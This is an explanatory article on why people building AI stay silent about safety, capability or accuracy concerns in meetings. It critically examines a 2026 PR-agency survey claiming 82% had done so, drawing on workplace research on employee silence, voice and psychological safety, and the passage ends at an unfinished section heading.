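# Why AI workers stay silent about safety concerns in meetings

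## What it means to stay silent at work

In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026) reported the result in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, published on the technology news site Tech.co on 26 October.

AI workers here are people who work on building AI. Organisational psychologists call what these workers described "employee silence" and its counterpart "employee voice". Both terms have narrower meanings than the everyday words, which affects how to interpret a figure like 82%.

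Suppose an engineer at an AI company is in a meeting about whether to release a new model. A colleague presents a safety test in which the model refused 98% of requests for dangerous help. The engineer suspects that some of the test questions were in the model's training data. If so, the model may have learned the right responses to those particular questions, and the score makes it look safer than it is. The head of product asks whether anyone has concerns, and the engineer says nothing.

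### When saying nothing counts as silence

The management scholars Pinder and Harlos define silence, in a widely used definition quoted by Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023) in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, as the intentional withholding of a genuine assessment of conditions at work from people who seem capable of changing them. The engineer fits this definition because she deliberately keeps her doubt from the head of product, who could delay the release. If she complains to a friend over lunch, she is still silent in this sense, because the friend can't delay anything. She also doesn't have to be sure she is right. Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International differences in employee silence motives*, use a definition that covers questions as well as ideas and concerns, so an unasked question about the training data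 also counts as silence.

Voice is the informal communication of ideas, concerns or opinions about work, meant to improve something. Most definitions add that it is discretionary, meaning that the employee chooses whether to do it. Lainidi and colleagues think this fits healthcare badly, because hiding a medical error has legal and moral consequences. It also fits some AI jobs badly. If a company employs an engineer to check safety tests, keeping her doubt to herself is closer to not doing her job than to withholding an optional contribution.

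*Reading the Wind*, a paper on how leaders' negative emotions affect employee silence, separates silence from low voice because a silent employee has an idea and suppresses it, while someone who rarely contributes may have no ideas to contribute. An observer who counts the comments made in the release meeting can't tell these two people apart. Researchers mostly have to ask, so much of the evidence on silence comes from people's own reports.

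People can also speak in a meeting and still stay silent about a concern. The engineer might make a harmless remark about the layout of the results and leave out the part that matters. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026), a field study whose authors include Thilo Tamme and Andrej Levin, found something like this at a global management consulting firm, where employees rated a set of themes in a short survey and then discussed them with an AI voice interviewer. In 20–41% of the 44 sessions, depending on how high a rating has to be to count as favourable, an employee rated a theme favourably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. That is a small sample from one firm, but a much larger body of data also suggests that voice and silence are not opposites. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation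 of only −0.15 between the two, where −1 would mean that more of one always went with less of the other.

A worker who stays quiet in a meeting may still raise the concern later or through someone else. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, reviewed 19 reports of interviews with nurses and separated concerns that nurses delayed or rerouted from concerns that they never expressed. Some operating room nurses in Jordan saved non-urgent points for the end of surgery, partly because an argument in front of the patient could undermine confidence in the team. Some nurses in China asked a colleague who got on better with the head nurse to pass on a suggestion. Chen and colleagues count these as expression, as long as the concern is eventually delivered. By that standard, an engineer who says nothing in the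 meeting but writes to her manager that evening has not been silent about the test. She could still truthfully tell Movchan that she had stayed quiet in a meeting, so the 82% may include people like her.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, through a formal channel or outside the organisation. (Laws that protect whistleblowers define it more narrowly.) Scholars disagree about whether it is a form of voice. The management scholar Morrison's definition of voice excludes external whistleblowing, according to The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of her review. The economist Albert Hirschman, who started this line of research in 1970, defined voice far more broadly, to include everything from petitioning a manager to protests meant to mobilise public opinion (reproduced in Nieberle and Fladerer's 2025 *Voice Echoes*). Under either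 definition, a worker who never contacts a regulator or a journalist has not necessarily kept silent, because she may have told her boss everything she had to say.

### Three reasons for holding back

In *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) sorted silence by motive, and later researchers have mostly kept their scheme.

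Some workers stay silent out of **fear of consequences**, which is called defensive silence. The engineer thinks her manager will hold an objection against her. One serious consequence is retaliation, which means punishing a worker for raising a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or exclusion. Chen and colleagues include the account of an emergency department nurse who said she stayed silent because she worried about retaliation from management. Other nurses feared milder consequences, such as a misunderstanding or a strained relationship with someone they worked with. Workers can also be afraid when nobody has been punished. An orthopaedic nurse hesitated to disagree with her leader in departmental discussions, though the study she was interviewed for did not report any punishment for disagreeing.

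**Acquiescent silence** is staying quiet because you believe speaking is useless. An engineer might not raise a concern, for example, because they assume the company has already settled on the release date. A questionnaire in *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* describes this motive as "nothing would have changed anyway". Among the nurses, this belief often came from experience. Some stopped making suggestions after repeated rejection, and one questioned whether anyone would listen to a staff nurse.

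**Prosocial silence** is staying quiet to protect colleagues. The engineer likes the colleague who ran the test and doesn't want to embarrass him in front of the head of product. Chen and colleagues are careful with this category because a nurse who says she kept quiet to preserve a working relationship may be protecting the team, her own position, or both.

Knoll and colleagues also measure a selfish motive, which would apply if the engineer kept quiet because her bonus depended on the release.

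The motives mix in practice. When a manager rejects a suggestion and also criticises the person who made it, that person learns that speaking is both useless and dangerous. Van Dyne and colleagues argue that observers are more likely to misjudge why someone is silent than why someone speaks. This matters for anyone trying to fix the problem, since a promise that nobody will suffer for objecting won't help an engineer who stays silent because they think the date can't be changed. The survey's 82% covers people who kept quiet because speaking felt risky, so workers who kept quiet only because they saw no point would be in addition to that figure.

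### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is the usual name for the absence of that fear. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined it as team members' shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Members of such a team expect that they can object, ask a basic question or admit a mistake without the others punishing or humiliating them.

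Psychological safety is different from confidence in one's own ability or judgement. In an interview with the Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the US federal courts, Edmondson described it as confidence that candour will not be held against the speaker. So the engineer could be almost certain that the test is flawed and still keep quiet, or have only a vague suspicion and raise it without hesitation. Edmondson's original study of 51 teams in a manufacturing company supports this distinction. She measured psychological safety separately from team efficacy, a team's belief in its own ability. Psychological safety was associated with learning behaviour, but efficacy was not once she controlled for psychological safety.

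Psychological safety doesn't mean agreement either. Boston University's short guide *Psychological Safety* quotes Edmondson's warning that a cohesive group can be less willing to disagree. People on a close-knit test team might find it especially hard to question the test. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* summarises a later article by Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey, who add that leaders don't have to adopt every idea and that debates may well be uncomfortable. In a psychologically safe meeting, the head of product could listen to the engineer, explain why the release is going ahead, and release the model. That would not necessarily discourage the engineer from speaking up next time. Some South Korean nurses in the review by Chen and colleagues became more willing to speak after a manager explained why an issue could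 not be resolved.

People probably need more than psychological safety to speak up. Sherf and colleagues found that psychological safety was more closely related to silence than to speaking up, while the opposite was true of the belief that speaking up would have an impact. An engineer who feels safe may still need a reason to think that the meeting can change the decision.

### What the engineer can do

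An engineer can take several steps between saying nothing and telling a regulator, and she generally has more to lose with each one.

| Option | Cost to the engineer | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | None now; perhaps blame or regret later if the test proves wrong | None, and others may take her silence for agreement |
| Ask a mild question, such as where the test questions came from | Small | Depends on whether somebody else sees the point |
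| State the doubt in the meeting | May embarrass her colleague and annoy her manager in front of others | The people deciding hear it before they decide, and can ask for a new test |
| Tell the manager afterwards, or ask a trusted colleague to do it | Smaller, as nobody loses face in public | Good if the manager acts before the release; otherwise the concern stops with one person |
| Go over the manager's head, or use the company's formal reporting channel | The manager may see it as disloyal, and a written report may identify her | Can reach people with the power to stop the release, but an inquiry may take longer than the time left |
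| Tell a regulator | Possible loss of her job, a dispute over confidential information, and damage to her name with other employers | Can bring in outside pressure if the regulator has authority over the matter, often after the release |

The risks in the middle rows are real. Nieberle and Fladerer describe research in which managers and co-workers rejected, disparaged and even ostracized people who spoke up. A manager who feels threatened may also reject the point in front of others, and that rejection then lowers the speaker's standing with the colleagues who saw it.

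What a worker says matters as well as where she says it. Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which suggests an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which points to something harmful. Prohibitive voice may be riskier, because listeners become defensive and miss the good intention behind it. "This test result is unreliable" is prohibitive. A promotive alternative is to suggest rerunning the test with new questions, which would get the company much the same information and would probably be easier for the colleague who ran the test to hear. But if a worker softens a concern, the people deciding may not realise it is serious.

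Urgency can override all this, though not reliably. Nurses in South Korea told interviewers that they spoke up despite the interpersonal risk when a patient faced immediate harm. But one operating room nurse in Jordan avoided correcting people who resisted correction, even though she knew this could compromise sterile practice. The engineer has a less urgent reason to speak up than these nurses, because any harm from a flawed safety test would come later, if at all, and would affect people she can't see.

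The easier options also do not always work. Lainidi and colleagues note that inquiries into failures of medical care have found that organisations often ignored staff concerns until disaster was close. They add that people still regard whistleblowing as the most successful way to get long-standing problems addressed.

### Shares, vesting and a small industry

AI workers who speak up can risk their future in the industry and their equity. When respondents to the Movchan survey explained their silence, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting, Mousicos reported.

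Equity is a stake in a company, usually shares or a right to buy them. Technology companies often pay skilled staff partly in equity, which employees usually come to own gradually by staying for several years. This process is called vesting. Schedules vary, but four years is common, often with nothing vesting in the first year.

Suppose the engineer was promised $400,000 in shares when she joined, with a quarter vesting each year. After two years she owns half. If the company dismisses her then, she will normally lose the other half, worth $200,000 at the original price, or $600,000 if the share price has tripled. A new employer can match her salary and offer new shares, but it can't easily offer them at the price from two years ago. If her current company is privately owned, employees may be able to sell even vested shares only when the company allows it. She can work out what she stands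 to lose during the meeting, without anybody threatening her.

Blacklisting means that employers across an industry refuse to hire someone because of what that person said or did. It doesn't require an actual list. A private conversation between two managers is enough, and an applicant who never hears back can't tell whether one took place. Blacklisting matters more when there are fewer other employers. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, so an engineer with that specialism who falls out with one of them has few others to turn to.

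The field is also small. In Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview about the culture of AI development, the guest says very few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI. In a group that size, a hiring manager may well know someone who was in the meeting where a candidate raised a safety concern. The guest also describes "doomer", a dismissive word for people pessimistic about AI, as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. That is one observer's impression, but it suggests how a safety objection could hurt someone's reputation even if it was correct.

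Psychological safety offers limited help here because it is a belief about a team. Even if the engineer's colleagues take her objection well, she may still worry about what people at other companies will hear. The term "AI workers" could also describe someone who builds AI features at a bank or a retailer, but that person should worry less about this because they have many more places to apply.

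## The October 2026 survey of AI workers

Movchan Agency, which ran the survey, is a UK public relations firm that companies pay to get them into the news. It published the results on its own website in a post titled "82% of the people building AI have stayed silent about safety concerns", and Mousicos linked to that post from Tech.co.

Several facts about the survey were unavailable at the time of writing: how many people answered, how the agency found them, which countries they live in, what jobs they do, when they answered, and exactly what the agency asked. The agency may well have given some or all of this in its post. Without it, the 82% could come from 50 people who follow the agency on social media or from a random sample of 2,000 staff at AI companies, which would deserve much more trust.

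### The agency's interest and its record

A public relations firm gains when journalists repeat a striking number with its name attached. Mousicos also reports that many respondents would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and advises business leaders to foster transparency and trust if they want to keep talented staff. Public relations firms sell help with that. The result could still be right, but the agency had a reason to prefer wording and a headline that produce a high number.

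The agency also has a record of deceiving journalists. On 31 July 2026, three months before the survey appeared on Tech.co, *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) showed that the agency had been pitching stories through publicists who did not exist. One of them, "June Barton", had emailed Harrison Dupré offering an interview with the founder of RiseGuide, a self-improvement app. Barton's portrait carried the watermark of a face-generating website, and the web address in the email led to Movchan Agency's site. RiseGuide's founder said the company had not known.

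The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 such names were made up and said the practice was meant to be temporary, according to *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) from PRSA, an American trade body for public relations. Some of the pitches worked, and one reportedly led to a New York Post story about Joi AI, which sells AI-generated romantic partners.

Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports Movchan's explanation. She said the agency's email domain had developed reputation problems a few months earlier, so the agency bought substitute domains whose mailboxes came with names and pictures already attached. Her account is hard to reconcile with the fake publicists' emails that journalists found from 2025. Movchan promised that it would not happen again. The Tech.eu journalist had also received many genuine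 pitches from the agency over the years, and several had led to interviews, including one with the head of the AI company Gradient Labs.

None of this shows that the agency invented or altered its survey, since a firm that makes up a publicist can still run an honest poll. But it is a reason to rely less on the agency's word, and nearly everything about the survey depends on that word while the sample and the questions are unknown.

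Fake polls can spread widely before anyone checks them. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes Median Strategies, a previously unknown polling firm with no known connection to Movchan Agency, which confessed in August 2026 to faking results in two prominent American election races. One of its polls put a candidate 23 points ahead in the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and people following the race took it as confirmation of what they already believed. A published method gives other people something to check, although someone who invents results can invent a method too. If a sponsor names the company that supplied the respondents, for example, a journalist can ask that company to confirm it.

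Commercial sponsors can provide this sort of detail. WalkMe, a software company with an obvious interest in how people use AI at work, paid for a survey that also asked about behaviour in meetings. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that Propeller Insights polled 2,037 working adults in the United States. The share who admitted pretending in a meeting to know about AI fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026. With a sample that large, chance alone would usually move such a figure by only about two percentage points, so the 17-point drop is probably more than noise. Readers can't make the same check on the Movchan survey without knowing how many people took part.

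### What the respondents answered

The table gives the results that Mousicos reported, with the group of people that each percentage seems to cover.

| Answer | Share | Who the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| Had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky | 82% | Apparently everyone surveyed |
| Had done so more than once | 54% | Unclear: everyone surveyed, or only those who had stayed quiet |
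| Stayed quiet for fear of being blacklisted in the industry | 42% | Probably only those who had stayed quiet |
| Stayed quiet for fear of losing equity or vesting | 40% | Probably only those who had stayed quiet |
| Would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability | 72% | Everyone surveyed |
| Thought their company's claims about AI's capabilities were overstated | Nearly 1 in 4 | Apparently everyone surveyed |
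| Would leave for a company with a more honest public position | "Many" (exact share unavailable) | Unclear |

The rows don't show whether the 54% who had stayed quiet repeatedly are a share of everyone surveyed or only of those who had stayed quiet. In the first case, about two thirds of those who had stayed quiet had done so repeatedly. In the second, about 44% of everyone surveyed had.

If the figures for blacklisting and equity cover only the silent workers, roughly a third of everyone surveyed named each one. It is also unclear whether people could choose more than one reason. If they could choose only one, 18% of the silent workers chose something else. If they could choose several, and nearly everyone who feared for their equity also feared blacklisting, as many as 58% chose neither. Those people might have worried about annoying a manager or missing a promotion, which are more ordinary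 fears that a company could address more easily.

It is hard to know what the 72% who would support a pause were agreeing to. A memorandum could be anything from a statement of opinion to a binding agreement between companies, and a pause could last a month or ten years. Answering a survey is also less risky than signing an open letter that an employer can read. Since 82% had kept a concern to themselves and only 72% would back the pause, at least 10% of those surveyed had stayed quiet about a concern but would not back a pause. Silence in this sample was therefore not confined to people who think AI is moving too fast.

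Mousicos discusses the claims about capability under a heading that says leaders are overclaiming, but just under one in four respondents said this about their company. Since 82% had stayed quiet about something at work, at least 57% had stayed quiet but did not call their company's claims overstated. Perhaps their concern was about something else, or they had it at a previous job. Either way, most of the people who stayed quiet don't seem to think that their current employer is misleading the public.

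The result on willingness to leave is probably the survey's weakest. Hardly anyone would tell a pollster that they prefer a less honest employer. Resigning also usually means giving up unvested shares, and 40% named losing those shares as a reason for staying quiet. People who stay quiet in meetings to protect their shares may not be willing to lose them by resigning.

### Who the respondents might be

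Mousicos describes the respondents as people working directly on the technology. That could mean anyone from a researcher who trains models at a frontier developer to a product manager at a start-up whose fitness app runs on another company's model. Both might stay quiet in a meeting for the same reason, but their silence could lead to very different harms.

The answers contain one clue. If about a third of the sample feared losing equity, then at least that many people had some to lose, which points towards start-ups and technology companies and away from hospitals or government departments. It doesn't say how many respondents, if any, worked at a frontier developer. (It also doesn't show that employers really take equity away from people who object, a question on which OpenAI's exit agreements are better evidence.)

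How the agency recruited respondents matters at least as much. If it asked its own contacts, the sample would lean towards companies like its clients. If it posted a link on social media, the people who clicked would be those interested in the subject.

Movchan Agency might instead have used a paid online panel, where people answer surveys for small rewards. Panels are reasonable for surveying the general public but risky for a rare occupation, because some members claim jobs they don't have in order to qualify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel has 10,000 members and 100 of them build AI. If only 2% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to, the survey gets 198 impostors and 100 AI workers, so about two thirds of its answers come from the wrong people. A careful pollster can reduce this problem by asking questions that only someone in the field could answer, but it is not known whether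 Movchan Agency did so.

### Safety, capability and accuracy

The agency's title and the Tech.co headline are both about safety, but the survey question was broader. Mousicos describes it in the article as being about a safety, capability or accuracy concern.

The engineer from the release meeting would answer "yes" if she kept quiet about her doubt about the safety test. She would give the same answer if her concern were about accuracy, and she stayed silent in a meeting about a customer service chatbot that she knows sometimes quotes the wrong refund period. She would also give it if her concern were about capability, and she said nothing while a sales team prepared a slide claiming that the company's product can do a month's bookkeeping without help, though she has seen it fail at this. The headline would describe all three cases as silence about safety.

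The categories overlap. An accuracy problem in a tool that suggests drug doses is also a safety problem, and a company that overestimates what its model can do may give it work that it can't do safely. Still, the total doesn't show how many respondents had a safety concern in mind. The share of these respondents who did could be anything up to 82%.

The word "safety" covers many kinds of concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey in which nearly 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns about AI and analysts sorted the answers by topic. Most of the researchers were more concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI than with apocalyptic scenarios. Deliberate misuse by criminals or members of the public accounted for 10.6% in the table of the most common topics. These were opinions about AI in general, so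 we can't use them to break down the Movchan figure by type of concern. But they make it unlikely that 82% of AI workers are privately worried about catastrophe in meetings.

### The reason inside the question

The question, as Mousicos gives it, has two parts, and a yes means both that the person stayed quiet and that they did so because speaking felt professionally risky. Pollsters call this a double-barrelled question and try to avoid it because a single answer can't show which part the person was responding to.

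If the question counted only silence that came from fear, the survey cannot show that fear is the main reason AI workers stay silent. An engineer who kept quiet because she thought the release date was already fixed would be in the 18%, alongside people who have always spoken up. To compare fear with a sense of futility, the agency would have had to ask everyone who had stayed quiet why they did so, and offer futility as one of the answers.

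The built-in reason could also have changed how many people said yes. Few people like to admit that they noticed a problem and let it pass, but it is easier when the question supplies a sympathetic excuse such as "it felt professionally risky." This would push the figure up, while leaving out people with other reasons would push it down. Without the exact wording, there is no good way to tell which effect was larger. The agency might have asked about silence and its reasons in two separate questions, which the article then combined in one sentence. In that case, most of this criticism would not apply.

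The word "felt" also matters, because workers can overestimate or underestimate the risk. The survey is evidence of what workers expect, but the cases in which companies dismissed dissenters are better evidence of what happens to people who dissent.

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports research by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which 30% of employees said that fear of retaliation made it feel unsafe to report harmful or unethical AI behaviour inside their company. Those employees use AI tools and mostly don't build them, but the gap between 30% and 82% doesn't show that builders are more afraid, because the questions also differ. Writer's question is about how someone feels now, while the Movchan question is about whether something has ever happened, so the results would differ even if the same people answered both.

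A better set of questions would take only a minute longer to answer. The agency could first ask whether the person had a concern about an AI system in the past twelve months, and what kind. It could then ask those who had one whether they raised it in the meeting, raised it later, or never raised it, and finally ask those who held back why. The agency could then report silence as a share of people with concerns rather than of all respondents, and an engineer who emailed her concern to her manager that evening could answer that she raised it later.

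### How workers who usually speak up could produce 82%

Asking people whether they have ever done something gives a high figure even for fairly rare behaviour, because doing it once is enough to count. Most drivers have broken a speed limit at some time, but that doesn't tell us how fast they usually drive.

The following illustration uses invented inputs and is not an estimate. Suppose that every AI worker has had ten concerns in meetings over their career, and that each time they had the same chance, p, of keeping quiet, regardless of what they did the other times. The chance that a worker spoke up all ten times is (1 − p)¹⁰. The survey found that 18% had never stayed quiet, so (1 − p)¹⁰ must equal 0.18, which makes p about 0.16. Workers would then raise about 84% of their concerns, but 82% of workers would still have stayed silent at least once.

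The fewer concerns each person had, the higher the chance of silence on each occasion has to be. With five concerns each, that chance is 29%. The last column below shows how many workers would have stayed quiet more than once under the same assumptions.

| Concerns per worker | Chance of silence each time | Silent at least once | Silent more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| 2 | 58% | 82% | 33% |
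| 5 | 29% | 82% | 45% |
| 10 | 16% | 82% | 48% |
| 20 | 8% | 82% | 50% |

The reported 54% helps a little in choosing between these rows. It rules out the first, since many people had stayed quiet more than once. If the 54% covers only the silent workers, it comes to 44% of the whole sample, close to the row for five concerns. If it covers everyone, it is higher than any row in the table. That could be chance in a small sample, but the assumption of an equal chance for everyone could also be wrong, because some workers or workplaces may be much quieter than others.

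In real workplaces, silence probably clusters within certain teams. An engineer whose manager snapped at her the first time she objected is more likely to keep quiet the second time, and so are the colleagues who watched. A company that wanted to act on the survey would do better to find out which teams are quiet than to remind the whole staff that it values openness.

The calculation also gives every concern equal weight. Someone might speak up about nine small problems and stay quiet about the tenth because it was serious enough to delay a release. The chance of silence would then be only 10%, even though the company never heard the most important concern.

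### Sample size and who chose to answer

Even a random sample gives a slightly different result each time, because chance decides who is in it. Pollsters express this variation as a margin of error, usually calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of people who answered. If they repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that margin of the true share.

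If 100 people answered, for example, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points, so a result of 82% would fit a true share anywhere from about 74% to 90%. With 500 people, the margin would be about 3.4 points. Even a small random sample would be enough to show that a clear majority of AI workers had stayed quiet at least once.

The sample size matters more for the more detailed results. If 500 people answered and 410 of them gave their reasons, the margins of error on the 42% who feared blacklisting and the 40% who feared losing equity are each nearly five points. With 100 respondents, they are nearly eleven. The two-point gap therefore does not show that AI workers worry more about their reputation than their shares.

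All of this assumes a random sample, and there is no sign that the survey had one. A larger worry is that people who had stayed silent were more willing to take part. Someone who regrets not speaking up in a meeting may welcome the chance to report it, while a colleague who has never had the problem may ignore the invitation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agency invites 1,000 AI workers, and 600 of them (60%) have at some time stayed quiet about a concern. If 30% of those 600 respond and 10% of the other 400 do, the agency gets 180 "yes" answers and 40 "no" answers, so 82% of the answers are "yes". Everyone told the truth and the agency calculated correctly, but the result is 22 points too high because the workers who had stayed quiet were three times as likely to respond.

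| How likely silent workers were to answer, compared with others | True share if the survey shows 82% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 90% |
| Equally likely | 82% |
| Twice as likely | 69% |
| Three times as likely | 60% |
| Five times as likely | 48% |
| Ten times as likely | 31% |

A bigger sample wouldn't have corrected this error. If the agency had invited 100,000 people and they had responded at the same rates, it would have had 22,000 answers, a tiny margin of error and the same wrong figure of 82%.

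The first row is included because the bias could also run the other way. A worker who is too frightened to object in a meeting may not want to say so to a public relations firm, especially one that regularly talks to journalists. If the workers with the most to fear also avoided the survey, 82% would be too low. The agency could have made this less likely by collecting answers anonymously and saying so clearly in the invitation.

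### What an imperfect survey can still detect

A defender of the survey could answer that it is still a useful warning even if the exact percentage is wrong. When most respondents describe the same experience, a sensible company would look into it without waiting for a random sample.

The arithmetic of self-selection supports this reply. For the true share of silent workers to be as low as 20%, they would need to have been about 18 times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. A link posted in a forum for disillusioned AI workers could perhaps attract a group that lopsided, but an ordinary panel or mailing list probably wouldn't. So if the respondents were real AI workers answering honestly, silence of this kind probably isn't rare.

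*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report which also found that workers at some of the leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. One of the report's co-authors said that the level of concern was difficult to overstate. That finding is more than two years old, and workers who have concerns do not necessarily keep them from their employers. But the report suggests that workers at the most important companies had concerns they could have stayed silent about.

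The smoke alarm comparison works only if some workplaces would get a low share of yes answers. But most people in most professions might say they had at least once held back one of the three kinds of concern because speaking felt risky. If 82% of a company's own staff said yes, the company would not know whether its problem was serious or ordinary.

The survey makes it reasonable to believe that a substantial number of AI workers have, at least once, kept a concern about their work to themselves because they thought raising it might hurt them, and that their fears include blacklisting and lost equity. That is enough reason for a manager to ask her own team privately what they didn't say at the last release meeting. The survey does not show that 82% of all AI workers are silent about safety, that they stay silent most of the time, or that fear stops them more often than the belief that speaking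 up would be useless. It also does not show that their silence has led to any harm, because the respondents' concerns may have been mistaken, or someone else may have raised them.

The survey also can't show that AI companies are worse than other employers. As far as Mousicos reports, the agency asked only AI workers. The 82% would suggest that AI companies are worse if only half of all nurses and engineers gave the same answer, but not if nine in ten did.

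## Silence about problems in other workplaces

When researchers and companies asked people in many other jobs whether they keep quiet about problems, between about 25% and 85% said they did, depending on the study. Much of that range probably comes from differences in the questions. The 82% figure for AI workers is near the top, but so is the result of the study most similar to the Movchan survey.

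### What 40 employees had not told their bosses

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports on interviews with 40 full-time employees from industries including consulting, financial services, advertising and pharmaceuticals. All 40 were also studying management part-time at a large urban university, where the researchers recruited them in class and offered a chance to win a restaurant gift certificate. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes.

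Of the 40, 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with someone above them. Yet 51% said they were generally comfortable speaking to their boss or management about problems. Since only 15% had never held back, at least 36% were generally comfortable speaking up but had still held back at least once.

Another 23% said they were not comfortable at all, and the rest could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of this last group could raise a problem with a particular task but not a wider concern about the organisation. An engineer in this group might report a bug in the code for a safety test, but not ask whether the company should release the model.

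The employees had most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it (35%), pay (27.5%), disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%), and ethics or fairness (20%). Safety was not a category, but the engineer who suspects that her colleague's test is flawed would fit the two most common ones, because she doubts both his work and the process that let it through. Similarly, a man at a not-for-profit organisation said that staff generally didn't tell the project directors about holes in the research process.

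The interviewers let people explain their silence in their own words, then sorted the answers into five fears and beliefs. The table applies each one to the engineer in the release meeting.

| Reason for silence | Share | How it might apply to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% | People will think she always finds something wrong |
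| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | The colleague who ran the test will stop helping her |
| Belief that speaking up is futile | 25% | The company will release the model anyway |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | Her manager will pass her over for promotion |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% | Her colleague will get into trouble |

These percentages represent 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 of the 40 people, so one or two different answers could change the order. The result is better evidence that no single fear dominates than that fear of being labelled is the most common. Most people gave more than one reason, and many mentioned circumstances that made speaking harder, such as their own inexperience or low rank (32.5%) and a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation (30%).

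Milliken and colleagues explain how being labelled a troublemaker can damage an employee's career even if nobody decides to punish her. Her colleagues hear her next question as an attempt to cause trouble, trust her less, and leave her out of discussions. She then has difficulty getting the information and help she needs, her work gets worse, and her chances of promotion fall. One woman at a consulting firm said she was less worried about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family".

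The researchers based their theory of this sequence on what employees expected to happen, and did not follow anyone who had spoken up to see whether it did. They acknowledge that their interviewees were fairly young and inexperienced, and that people may misremember old events. They suspect that, if anything, the interviews understated silence, because American business students like to see themselves as people who speak their minds.

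Of the 34 employees who had held back, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. If that is typical, a problem can be common knowledge among staff and still not reach the person who could fix it. There may also be fewer hidden problems than silent employees, since several people may be silent about the same one.

### Unspoken rules about speaking up

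Some people stay silent even when their manager seems open and the company gives them ways to raise concerns. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, tried to explain this with beliefs that people hold about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, and that they take for granted and rarely examine. A blog post about their paper, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of these beliefs, which work as unspoken rules:

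- Criticising a practice means criticising the boss, because managers feel that they own the way things are done.
- You need solid data or a solution before you say anything.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in public.
- Speaking up hurts your career.

Someone who follows these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as observing that unwillingness to speak is sometimes felt as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. The engineer might feel that a release meeting is the wrong place to question a colleague's test. If a pollster asked whether she had stayed quiet because speaking felt professionally risky, she might honestly say no.

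Detert and Edmondson carried out four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation. They noticed that people there held back even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to check whether people elsewhere had similar beliefs about speaking up. In the last two studies, they developed questionnaires to measure how strongly a person holds each of five such beliefs. The resulting scale has 20 statements, four for each belief.

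Detert and Edmondson then tested whether the rules helped predict silence after accounting for other known influences, such as personality, attitudes to work and the workplace itself. For example, two engineers might be equally confident and rate their manager as equally open, but one believes more strongly that nobody should embarrass the boss. If people with the stronger belief consistently report more silence, the belief helps predict silence beyond what the other measures can. The rules did improve the prediction. This doesn't prove that they cause silence, because someone who often keeps quiet may come to believe in a rule that justifies it.

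Researchers disagree about where people's unspoken rules about speaking up come from. Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn them from early experiences with authority figures, such as parents, teachers and sports coaches. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), a Harvard dissertation, found evidence that the rules are stable. Making people angry or afraid generally didn't change how strongly they held them. In four organisations, people who held the rules more strongly kept more to themselves, but members of the same team were not especially alike in how strongly they held them. Glassenberg concluded that the workplace has little effect on the rules.

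Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations in Portugal for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships*, a study of how silence relates to these rules and to managers' openness. The team a person belonged to accounted for about 23% of the variation in how strongly people held unspoken rules about speaking up. People with more open managers reported less silence, both from fear and from a sense of futility, and the relationship was stronger for futility.

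The Portuguese result shows that teams can share these rules, but it doesn't show that people learn them at work. Knoll and colleagues point out that a manager may hire people with similar beliefs, or those who disagree may leave. This matters to an AI company because a manager's next reaction to an objection could make a great difference if engineers learn the rules by watching what happens to colleagues. A manager who says "my door is always open" may change little if engineers have held the rules since childhood.

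### Why meetings make speaking up harder

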